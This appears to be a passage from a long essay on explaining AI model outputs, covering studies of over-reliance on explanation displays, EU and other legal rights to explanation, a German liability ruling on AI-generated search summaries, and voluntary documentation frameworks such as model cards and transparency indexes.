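The form of the explanation matters too. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tables of data and one with text, in which non-experts worked with simple models. Only explanations that showed similar examples improved people's overall performance. Displays that marked the important parts of the input came second on the text task but did worse than the control condition on the table task.

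The dashboard that misled people about the bar exam also included similar examples. The difference is likely in what the examples show. A similar case helps a reader judge a model if it shows both the model's prediction and the actual outcome, but Correll and colleagues deliberately showed only the outcome.

Readers can't be expected to catch a bad explanation by themselves. According to *AI Knows Best?*, most people who see a flawed explanation of a correct decision try to make sense of the explanation rather than doubt the decision. They are more likely to question the AI when a picture and a text contradict each other.

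Another approach is to check the reader's interpretation. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which people type what they think a chart shows. A language model turns the sentence into a claim that can be tested against the data, and the tool highlights the relevant part of the chart or draws a better one. In one example, a user looked at a scatter plot and thought that blood pressure raised the predicted progression of diabetes in most patients. A second chart made it easier to compare the number of patients on each side and showed that this was wrong.

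In a pilot with 25 people, participants who had missed an error in a statement caught it 56% of the time after seeing the improved chart. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of them might have caught it just by looking again. One interviewee said that typing an interpretation had itself made him think critically, so a simpler version that asks people to do this without the language model might also help.

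### What a study of learning adds

In the Transformer Explainer study, people learned more from the tool than from a blog post or a video. The study also shows why learners' impressions are a poor guide to how much they have learned. People who had watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as those who had used the tool, but they did no better than the blog readers on Cho and colleagues' closed-book quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to not remembering the details during the quiz.

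A smooth presentation can make people feel that they understand a model when they don't. One interactive tool may have prevented this by letting people change the text and settings and immediately see whether they had guessed the effect correctly. Of its 30 users, 26 named this interactivity among the most helpful features. Scores were comparatively low on feed-forward networks, the only topic without interactive elements of its own.

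This finding and the claim that people won't interact with explanations concern different people, so they need not conflict. Cho and colleagues recruited only people who said they wanted to learn how these models work, paid them, and excluded 38 of the 128 for failing checks on their attention and honesty. One check removed anyone who had used the material for five minutes or less, and those are the people Marai and colleagues worry about. The quiz also came straight after the lesson and tested knowledge of how transformers work. Someone who can explain attention heads may still follow a wrong triage rating. Interactive displays suit willing learners, but a person who has to act on a prediction needs to see the main caution from the start.

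### Measuring decisions

User satisfaction is easy to measure but can be misleading. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that steps that reduce over-reliance often make a tool harder and less pleasant to use. A team that kept only the displays its users liked would therefore tend to remove the ones that made them think.

Agreement with the model is not enough either. Suppose the hospital's model labels messages "urgent" or "routine" and is right 80% of the time. If $p$ is the model's accuracy, $a$ the share of its correct ratings that nurses follow, and $b$ the share of its wrong ratings that they follow, the share of correct decisions is

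$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The next table compares three invented displays.

| Display | Correct ratings followed | Wrong ratings followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Persuasive display | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Informative display | 90% | 40% | 84% |

The persuasive display improves decisions by 12 points although it doesn't help nurses recognize when the model is wrong. It makes them follow a fairly good model more often, and they still do worse than the model alone, which is right 80% of the time. Only the informative display makes the nurses and the model together more accurate than the model alone. A test of a display should therefore recruit the people who will read it at work, include enough cases where the model is wrong, report $a$ and $b$ separately, and compare the result with the nurses alone and the model alone.

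*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, measured people's choices and their stated trust separately, which is a good practice to follow. It also divides remedies for over-reliance into those that explain the system or show how certain it is, and those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves. The hospital could try the second kind by asking nurses for their own rating before showing the model's.

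Displays of uncertainty need the same testing. Wall and colleagues discuss an experiment with COVID-19 forecasts in which people most trusted charts with a single line or a single shaded interval, but predicted the trend in deaths poorly from them. When the researchers labelled the same 95% interval as 25%, 50% or 99%, people's trust did not change in proportion. Charts with six to nine separate forecasts did fairly well on both trust and prediction, and adding more did not improve either. Including a shaded band therefore does not show that readers have understood the uncertainty.

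### Redesigning the bar exam dashboard

An honest dashboard would start with the people whom the rule gets wrong. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many there are. Compared with passing everyone, the rule makes a new error for each Black man who passed and corrects an error for each one who failed. The difference in accuracy is 1.1 percentage points of about 20,000 people, so

$$\text{passed} - \text{failed} \approx 0.011 \times 20{,}000 = 220$$

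The data come from Wightman (1998), in *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study*, where 1,062 of 1,368 Black candidates, or 77.6%, eventually passed. If Black men passed at the same rate, the records include about 400 of them, of whom 310 passed and 90 failed. The full table of predictions would then look roughly like this:

| | Passed the exam | Failed the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicted a pass | 18,650 | 950 |
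| Rule predicted a failure | 310 | 90 |

A reader told only that the rule was "93.7% accurate" would not know that it missed about 950 of the 1,040 people who failed, or that more than three quarters of its failure predictions were wrong.

The next table goes through the original dashboard and suggests a replacement for each item.

| Original item | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "AI system" from a prestigious university | Borrows authority | "A rule that uses only race and sex", with the name of whoever is responsible for it |
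| Candidate's full profile | Suggests that every detail counted | The same profile, with race and sex marked "used" and the rest marked "not used" |
| 93.7% accuracy | Has no baseline | "Right for 93.7%. Passing everyone would be right for 94.8%." |
| Overall accuracy statistics | Hide who bears the errors | The table of predictions above, separately for Black men and everyone else |
| Histograms of scores | Suggest a false cause | A test that changes one detail at a time: race or sex can reverse the prediction, while grades never do |
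| Similar candidates' exam results | Hide the model's predictions | Each candidate's prediction and result side by side, with the wrong ones marked |

The dashboard should put its most important sentence at the top, visible without a click: "This rule predicts that every Black man will fail, but most of them passed." Beside a prediction of failure, it should show the rule's record: "Of every 100 people this rule predicted would fail, about 22 failed." With around 400 cases, the sampling error on that figure would be about four points either way.

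The dashboard should also show what the rule leaves out. Wightman found that law-school grades and admission-test scores were the strongest predictors of passing, and the rule uses neither. It does use sex, although men and women passed at nearly the same rate (95.2% and 94.3%). The records describe people who started law school in 1991, so the dashboard should show that date and note that nobody has checked the rule on recent graduates.

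All this would take up less space than the original because the histograms are gone. Nobody could write a foundation model's rule in one sentence, but most of the replacements would still work. Beside each triage rating, the hospital could show how often ratings of that kind had been right, how often the nurses' own ratings would have been right, and whether changing the patient's sex had altered the result. It could add one recent case that the model got wrong and, if true, a note that the model doesn't have access to the patient's medical record.

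Nobody has tested the new bar exam dashboard, and readers might trust the rule because the dashboard is frank. Repeating the experiment with a fourth group that sees the dashboard would show how many people identify the rule and how often they follow its errors. If the dashboard works, people will agree with the rule less often and may also be less satisfied. The law school would then have little reason to keep the rule, since passing everyone is more accurate and fairer.

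## Meeting legal duties to explain

Makers of displays can usually decide what to disclose, but organisations that use a model to make decisions about people often can't, because some laws give those people a right to an explanation. The laws discussed here require certain information, but they don't require a heatmap, a feature page or any other particular display. A display is useful for complying with them only if it helps to provide that information.

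### Four articles of the AI Act

The 2024 AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them in their work. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are either part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I) or intended for a listed use such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III).

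Four of the Act's articles benefit different readers, though people often treat them as one duty of transparency. The dates reflect the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Who must do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must enable deployers to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
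| 50 | Providers and deployers must disclose that people are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older systems |
| 53 | Developers of general-purpose models must document them | 2 August 2025 |
| 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, with doubts described below |

Displays have the clearest role under *Article 13*. A heatmap built into credit-scoring software could help a loan officer "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as the article requires. The article also requires providers to supply instructions for use that are correct and clear. A provider would find it hard to defend instructions that rely on a heatmap no better than a random choice of words.

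According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires telling people certain facts, for example that they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. A label is enough to do this, and the article does not require reasons for a system's output.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which are roughly the same as foundation models. Their developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data. The article doesn't require them to explain individual answers.

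One of the amended rules could make more displays possible by giving some companies access to activations, though its wording doesn't guarantee that. A company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's closed model will have to agree in writing with the supplier on the information and "technical access" it needs to comply with the Act. The rule applies only from the same dates as Article 13, and breaking it can lead to a fine.

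### Did the right to an explanation move?

Article 86 still has the general starting date set in Article 113, 2 August 2026. The amending regulation delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Article 13, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

It is less certain whether anyone can use the right yet, because the wording allows two reasonable readings. Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, is among the delayed parts. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so it does not yet have to explain its decisions. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that the lawmakers could have delayed the right too.

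Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to systems launched before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a bank from Article 86 for any scoring system that it started using before 2 December 2027 and has not redesigned. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case is also delayed, so some people may have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was used.

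The right is also narrow. In the European Commission's current text of *Article 86*, it covers a deployer's decision based on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A 2024 survey wrongly claimed that the Act requires an explanation for every decision a language model makes. The right doesn't cover a chatbot's recipe suggestion, for example. It may cover decisions based on the hospital's triage model, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage.

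Finally, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. Another law already does so for many decisions, and it is currently stronger than Article 86.

### What counts as meaningful information

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision based solely on automated processing significantly affects them. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

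A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

The Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complicated the system is, so that the woman can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison. But the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise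 and intelligible.

The Court also suggested that it could be enough for the agency to give a counterfactual explanation, telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

The words "actually applied" matter most for visual explanations. A heatmap that looks sensible but doesn't match the model would not meet this standard, although the Court did not say how to test for a match. The GDPR's preamble calls for plain language and, "additionally, where appropriate", visualisation, so a picture is meant to accompany the words rather than replace them.

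Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court did not accept secrecy as a reason to refuse, but it also did not order full disclosure to the customer. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret, or says it includes other people's protected data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court found that an Austrian law that generally ruled out access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure resembles the tiered access that would let an auditor inspect the hospital's records, except that here the company can't choose who checks.

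In this case, the credit agency had to explain the score even though the phone company made the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this follows from an earlier ruling that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

BEUC, an association of European consumer organisations, wants regulators to read Article 86 in the same way. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should give people enough information to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it, and that deployers should explain decisions without waiting for a request. The first argument is persuasive, since the Court reasoned from the purpose of the right. But Article 86 differs more from the provision the Court interpreted than BEUC suggests. It requires an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main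 elements of the decision", not the logic of the processing, and it provides for explanations on request.

The GDPR itself may change. The law firm White & Case reported in the summer of 2026 that the Commission's proposed amendments were still under negotiation.

### The United States and Britain

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not a computer was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and a statement that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on the rules requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered, much as the Court of Justice does. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason as brief as "length of employment" can be enough.

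A ranked list of attributions therefore comes closer to meeting the American duty than the European one. The list could still include the wrong factors, because attribution methods often give different results.

Britain kept the GDPR's wording when it left the EU. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, organisations in Britain must also give meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences of automated decisions. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

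### Answering for what a model writes

A duty to explain a decision is different from liability for a false statement. A German court dealt with such liability in May 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google Search generates above its list of links.

A publishing house and its subsidiary found that a Google search for the company's name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary beginning with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The summary accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions and connected them with businesses they had nothing to do with. The regional court LG München I (2026) treated the summary as Google's own statement because it used new wording, had its own structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The legal protection for companies that merely host or list other people's content therefore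 did not apply.

Google pointed out that users could check the summary through the links beside it. Such links are a simple visual explanation, since they are supposed to show where a claim comes from. Here they were misleading, as the first source listed did not mention the publishers. The court held that being able to check a statement does not release whoever made it from liability. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

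The ruling is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Security Management reported that Google would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, compares the ruling with a second German decision that took a different approach. Under both decisions, however, a provider lost the protection of a neutral intermediary if the output counted as its own statement. The Munich court did not decide that anyone must explain how a model works. It also found that the AI Act did not help the publishers, because the Act only let them complain to a regulator.

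A source link or heatmap is unlikely to protect the maker of a display if the text beside it is false. A bank that lets a language model write its refusal letters should expect to be held responsible for their contents.

### A refused loan and a heatmap

Suppose a bank in the EU uses a language model to read loan applications. The model estimates an 11% risk that one applicant won't repay, and the bank automatically refuses anyone above 8%. She asks why. The bank has a heatmap of her application, made by deleting one phrase at a time. Deleting the darkest phrase, "overdrawn in March", lowers the estimate by 2 percentage points, and deleting the next darkest, "fixed-term" in the description of her job, lowers it by 1.5.

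If the bank sends her only the heatmap, she will probably conclude that she was refused because of the overdraft. The bank can check this by changing the facts and rerunning the model. Without the overdraft, the estimate is 9% and she is still refused, but with a permanent job instead of a fixed-term one, it is 7% and she gets the loan. Deleting "fixed-term" only removed information about what kind of job she had, while replacing it with "permanent" gave the model a different fact. The heatmap correctly showed the effect of deletion, but that did not answer the question she had asked.

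| What she needs under the GDPR | What the heatmap provides | What the bank should add |
|---|---|---|
| Which of her data the bank used | Part of it: phrases in her application | Data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency's score |
| How the data led to a refusal | Nothing about the 8% limit | The estimate, the limit and what happens above it |
| An account of the process actually applied | Some evidence, if the heatmap passes faithfulness tests | The results of the reruns |
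| A concise and intelligible form | Colours that she may misread | A few plain sentences, placed first |
| A way to contest the decision | Nothing | How to reach a person who can change it |

A sufficient answer could begin like this: "A computer program estimated an 11% risk that you would not repay this loan, and we refuse applications above 8%. With a permanent job, your estimate would have been 7% and we would have approved the loan. Having no overdraft would not have been enough alone." The bank would then list the data and say how to request a review by a member of staff. If it considers the 8% limit a trade secret, it has to submit the limit to the authority or a court and can't simply leave the applicant without an explanation.

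The bank should also test the effect of changing details that it would rather not mention. If a different nationality would have brought her estimate below 8%, a letter that mentioned only her job would hardly describe the principles actually applied. Testing whether the model treats whole groups differently may require data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR specially protects. The July regulation does not require deployers to run this test, but it allows them to use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must delete the data afterwards.

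The answer may change if a loan officer makes the final decision. The GDPR right then depends on whether the officer really decides or mostly follows the score. Article 86 was written for such decisions, and no heatmap of the model can show the officer's part in them. For consumer loans, however, the applicant may not need Article 86. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives her a right to a clear explanation whenever the assessment involves automated processing of her data, even if a person made the decision. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

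## Using and judging frameworks and guidelines

The legal duties cover only some decisions and let the maker choose the display. Researchers and standards bodies have therefore proposed voluntary frameworks to make good practice routine. Some set out ethical obligations, some prescribe documents, and one publicly scores companies. Before adopting a framework, a hospital should find out what it requires, who would check the result and whether anyone has shown that it helps.

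### Obligations for people who make displays

Correll rejects the idea that people who make charts merely report facts. Somebody chose what to count and how to draw it, and those choices can shift power from one group to another. He proposes three obligations, which he treats as virtues to balance and not as fixed rules:

- **Make the invisible visible.** Show the labour behind the data, the uncertainty in it and the harm that the display could do.
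- **Collect data with empathy.** Gather no more than necessary, keep the people behind the numbers in view, and blur details that would expose them.
- **Challenge structures of power.** Help people contest decisions about them, lend skills to groups that lack them, and resist unethical work.

Correll also lists ways each obligation can backfire. Extra detail makes a chart harder to read, and companies with something to hide can exploit public doubt about experts. Merging groups to protect privacy can reverse a difference, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose a model catches 9 of 10 urgent cases among women and 80 of 100 among men at one clinic, and 30 of 100 among women and 2 of 10 among men at another. It does better for women at both clinics, but when the clinics are merged, it catches 35% of urgent cases among women and 75% among men.

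His most contentious suggestion is that people who can't risk protesting openly might slow down unethical work in other ways, such as understating the quality of their results, though he warns against doing this lightly. Understating results would be a bad habit for makers of explanations, because readers can't rely on published test results if the maker may have falsified them for a good cause.

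Correll's sharpest criticism, made in 2018, is that prominent work in his own field on visualising machine learning serves experts, and so gives power to the people who build a model rather than the people it is used to judge. This still applies to most displays of internal activity. A circuit graph may help a developer repair the hospital's triage model, and patients benefit if the repair works. But the developer decides which faults to look for, and a clearer graph would not change that unless patients could also contest their ratings.

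### Ethics cards and scattered advice

A printable deck of ethics cards from 2025 turns many of these obligations into questions for teams that combine AI with visualisation. The cards cover goals, tasks, technologies, principles, groups of people and challenges. A hospital team might discuss "privacy" alongside "people with health conditions" and a question about how to show hidden uncertainty. The discussion can reveal a problem before the team builds the display, but it doesn't oblige them to solve it.

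One card contains an answer instead of a question. According to the card, in fields such as healthcare it is often better to make a model easier to understand, even if this makes it somewhat less accurate. Correll had left open whether this is better, and the hospital should too, because a less accurate triage model may miss more emergencies.

There is plenty of more specific design advice, but it is hard to use. In June 2025, researchers discussed the reasons at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Navigating the Maze of Guidelines to Unify Visualization Design Recommendations* (Meyer, Quadri and Rosen) reports that the advice comes from theories, experiments, case studies and professional experience, with no common theory. Much of it is in papers that are difficult to read. A result from one laboratory may also not hold for other readers or tasks.

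Several participants warned against turning such results into rigid rules. Karen Schloss was concerned about linters, programs that check a chart against a list of rules. If the rules rest on incomplete knowledge, a linter can reject a good chart, approve a bad one and make the chart's designer overconfident. For example, a linter that checked a heatmap's colours and legend would approve a well-drawn heatmap that had nothing to do with the model.

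Petra Isenberg asked whether the field has any non-obvious guardrails, meaning rules that nearly always lead to failure when broken. The randomisation test may be a candidate for displays of models, though even its result can depend on the images used.

Michael Gleicher argued that designers need guidelines, even imperfect ones, and that advice must be usable, credible and easy to find as well as correct. His working group borrowed criteria that doctors use to judge clinical guidelines. It collected 41 properties of good guidance and wrote a template of 13 prompts for anyone publishing a guideline. Meyer and colleagues report that the group has yet to try the template on existing guidelines.

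### Model cards

Model cards are the best-known document of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people could compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as accuracy. A card's nine sections cover the model's details, intended use, relevant groups and conditions, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the first section gives the model's version, who is responsible for it and how to contact them.

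These details would help anyone checking a display, and results broken down by group can reveal unfairness. But none of the nine sections is for explanations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, while over 80% had nothing on interpretability.

Model cards are common, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, but more downloads don't show that people chose more suitable models.

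The contents of model cards are also hard to rely on. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers documented ethical issues selectively. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that models perform differently in independent use than their providers claim. Correll's objection also applies here, since *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model.

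### Principles and standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should supply a reason or evidence for its output, and its audience should be able to understand that explanation. Third, the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. Fourth, the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in the output is high enough. The third principle amounts to faithfulness, but NIST did not set a test or a passing score for it.

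IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from a professional association of engineers, is easier to check. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, for each of five audiences: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal cases. For users, level 3 requires a way to ask why the system has just done something, and level 4 requires a way to ask what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can see whether these functions exist, but would still need faithfulness tests to find out whether the answers are true.

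The newest of these documents is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254), first published in September 2025. It is a technical specification, which the two international standards bodies use for subjects still in development. It addresses the needs of different audiences, including the people a system affects, and describes methods for use from a system's design to its retirement. Pictures are one of six forms of explanation it covers. It is a guide to choosing methods, so using it does not show that a particular heatmap is sound.

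One weakness, at least in the March 2025 draft, is how ISO/IEC define an explanation. It can express either a rationale, on which the system based its decision, or a justification, which would be sufficient for the decision whether or not the system used it. Suppose a bank's model refused an applicant because of her nationality, although her overdraft alone would have been enough for a refusal. A letter that mentioned only the overdraft would count as an explanation under this definition, but it would fail NIST's third principle and probably the Court of Justice's requirement to explain what the company "actually applied".

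The draft also names a useful check, "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. This is close to the prediction test. An annex covers over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, privacy and information overload. Anyone who cites TS 6254 should state whether the display offers a rationale or a justification, and how they know. Members of the public who want to check the wording have to pay ISO/IEC 204 Swiss francs for a copy.

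### A score for companies

A public ranking puts more pressure on companies than a voluntary document. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (34), the model and its release (30), and its use (36). Seven companies submitted reports about their own practices, and the researchers gathered information on the other six with some help from AI agents. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

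The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this drop. The years are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition uses new indicators and includes companies not scored before. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

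The Index does not measure explanation, and none of its indicators covers heatmaps, feature pages or tests of faithfulness. Anthropic therefore gets no credit for its published interpretability tools, and a company could score 100 without explaining any answer. The closest indicator is whether users can see "intermediate tokens", such as a model's written reasoning, which may be unfaithful. Two indicators would still help people check displays, one on whether a company has a policy for numbering and retiring versions and one on whether it publishes a log of changes.

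### A framework for medical images

Jha, Durak and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Framework for Responsible Foundational Models in Medical Imaging*, recommend heatmaps and Shapley values for transparency, regular audits for bias, and a council to oversee ethics. For privacy, they propose federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without sending each other patient data.

In one example from Jha and colleagues, a model trained mostly on men with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, misses the disease in women. They suggest that interpretable AI might reveal that the model gives too little weight to important signs in female patients. It might, but comparing how many cases the model catches in women and men would reveal the problem more directly. Heatmaps would be more useful afterwards, for investigating the cause, and only if they passed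 a faithfulness test, which the framework does not include.

Its advice on measuring fairness is weaker still. Jha and colleagues list the Shannon diversity index among their measures of fairness. If $p_i$ is the share of outputs in category $i$, the index is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

In the earlier example, the triage model rated 30% of women and 30% of men as urgent. The index is 0.61 for both groups, although the model missed 12 urgent cases among women and only two among men. Diverse outputs can be useful in an image generator, but they don't show that a diagnostic model is fair.

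Jha and colleagues acknowledge that smaller hospitals may be unable to afford the audits and privacy measures, which could leave only rich institutions with ethical AI. They also acknowledge that clinicians may see the council as bureaucracy, and that the framework assumes hospitals collect and label data in the same way, which hospitals don't. They report no trial in a hospital.

### Who checks, and what happened

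| Proposal | What the maker does | Who checks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correll's obligations | Balances visibility, empathy and power | Nobody | Historical examples |
| Ethics cards | Discusses a set of questions | The team itself | The deck includes no trial |
| Dagstuhl template | Answers 13 prompts when publishing a guideline | Designers who use the guideline | Not yet tried on existing guidelines |
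| Model cards | Completes nine sections | Usually nobody | Common, with a moderate effect on downloads |
| NIST principles | Applies four principles | The organisation itself | Published without a trial |
| IEEE 7001 | Reaches a chosen level for each audience | An assessor, if the maker hires one | Published without a trial on foundation models |
| TS 6254 | Selects suitable methods | The organisation itself | Published without a trial |
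| Transparency Index | Discloses information on 100 points | Academic researchers | New disclosures in 2024, lower scores in 2025 |
| Medical imaging framework | Uses heatmaps, audits and privacy tools | A council | No trial |

The Index has the best evidence of changing what companies do. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The Index also has outside checkers, which most of the other proposals lack. A framework for displays should have them too, because makers who assess their own heatmaps have a reason to be lenient.

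### For and against common standards

The best argument for a common standard is that people can't compare displays when every maker reports different things. One company might publish a heatmap's result on a deletion test, while another publishes only a user's praise. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) makes a similar point about documents for whole AI systems, which can confuse buyers because their structure varies. An auditor with 200 displays to check also needs to find the model version and test results in the same place each time.

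A standard that prescribed specific methods would soon be out of date, though. Within 14 months of TS 6254's publication in September 2025, researchers had introduced natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, and had reopened the question of whether to study neurons or features. A rule requiring a feature page would have committed developers to one side of that unsettled question. TS 6254 avoids this by presenting its list of methods as incomplete.

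A single passing score would not suit every use. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) argues that requirements and tests should depend on the application. For example, automated lending needs stricter fairness requirements than factory quality control.

It therefore makes sense to standardise what makers disclose while leaving them free to choose their methods. Standardised disclosure does not prevent box-ticking, though. A language model can now write a model card, and it could fill in a form about a display just as fluently. The form should require facts that an outsider can check, such as the number of prompts, and include a space for failed tests. Random checks would also help. If 20 of 200 records were false, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one false record.

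### A one-page record for a display

The record below combines the most useful parts of these proposals. The fields for the version and the responsible person come from model cards, the list of omissions comes from Correll's first obligation, and the tests come from NIST's requirement that explanations be correct. The record also includes tests that failed or were not run, because listing only successes would make cherry-picking easy.

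The last column completes the record for a chart from Luger and colleagues' HeadVis paper. The chart shows how strongly an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from a country's name to the word "a" in a text about Zambia.

| Field | What to write | Entry for the HeadVis chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that a test could disprove | In this passage, the head attends less from "Zambia" than from most other African countries |
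| Model version | Name, version and the part shown | Claude Haiku 3.5, a head in the middle layers; the text gives no head number |
| Data | Source, amount, how chosen, and any privacy check | One passage about a trip to Zambia, chosen because the head's behaviour was puzzling; the text names no dataset and mentions no privacy check |
| Method | What the maker measured or changed | Replaced "Ivory Coast" with other countries and measured attention to "a" |
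| Settings | Choices that could alter the picture | The text does not specify which token counts when a name has several |
| Tests passed | Result and comparison | Attention was 0.87 for Ivory Coast, 0.08 for Zambia and 0.10 for Lusaka, its capital; a related test on 185 written sentences succeeded in 98% |
| Tests failed or missing | Weak results and tests not reported | The median for 51 other countries was only 0.27; no reported test on other heads or with this head switched off |
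| Omissions | What a reader might wrongly assume the display covers | What the head copies, whether it affects the model's answer, and what else the head does |
| Responsible person | Someone who will answer questions, and the date | Tom Conerly of Anthropic, the paper's contact, 4 May 2026 |

The paper's text supplies most of the entries, so completing the record would have taken its authors little extra work. But the paper doesn't name the dataset, so outsiders can't look for similar passages. The number of countries also needs explaining. Counting Ivory Coast and Zambia, the text accounts for 53, but the United Nations has 54 African members. One missing country would hardly change the median, but a published list would resolve the discrepancy.

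Other HeadVis displays need different settings in the record. Luger and colleagues note in the instructions for the public code that the display ignores the first token when finding the strongest attention, and they recommend storing only the larger weights. These are reasonable ways to save space and reduce clutter, but a reader who didn't know about the first setting could mistake a head that attends mostly to the first token for an active one. The data field is easier to complete for the Neuronpedia pages because Lin and Chanin name the collection they used.

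The record is mainly for people who check displays, so on its own it would repeat the fault that Correll criticised. General readers need a caption such as "In one passage, this head attended less from 'Zambia' than from most other African countries. The researchers only partly understand why." The caption can link to the full record.

Nobody has tested this record, and it could become another form that people complete without thinking. A trial could give two groups of auditors the same 20 displays, five of them with planted faults, such as a heatmap that does no better than highlighting words at random. One group would also get the records, completed by the displays' makers. If that group did not find more of the faults than the other group, or if it rejected more of the sound displays, the record would need changing before anyone made it compulsory.
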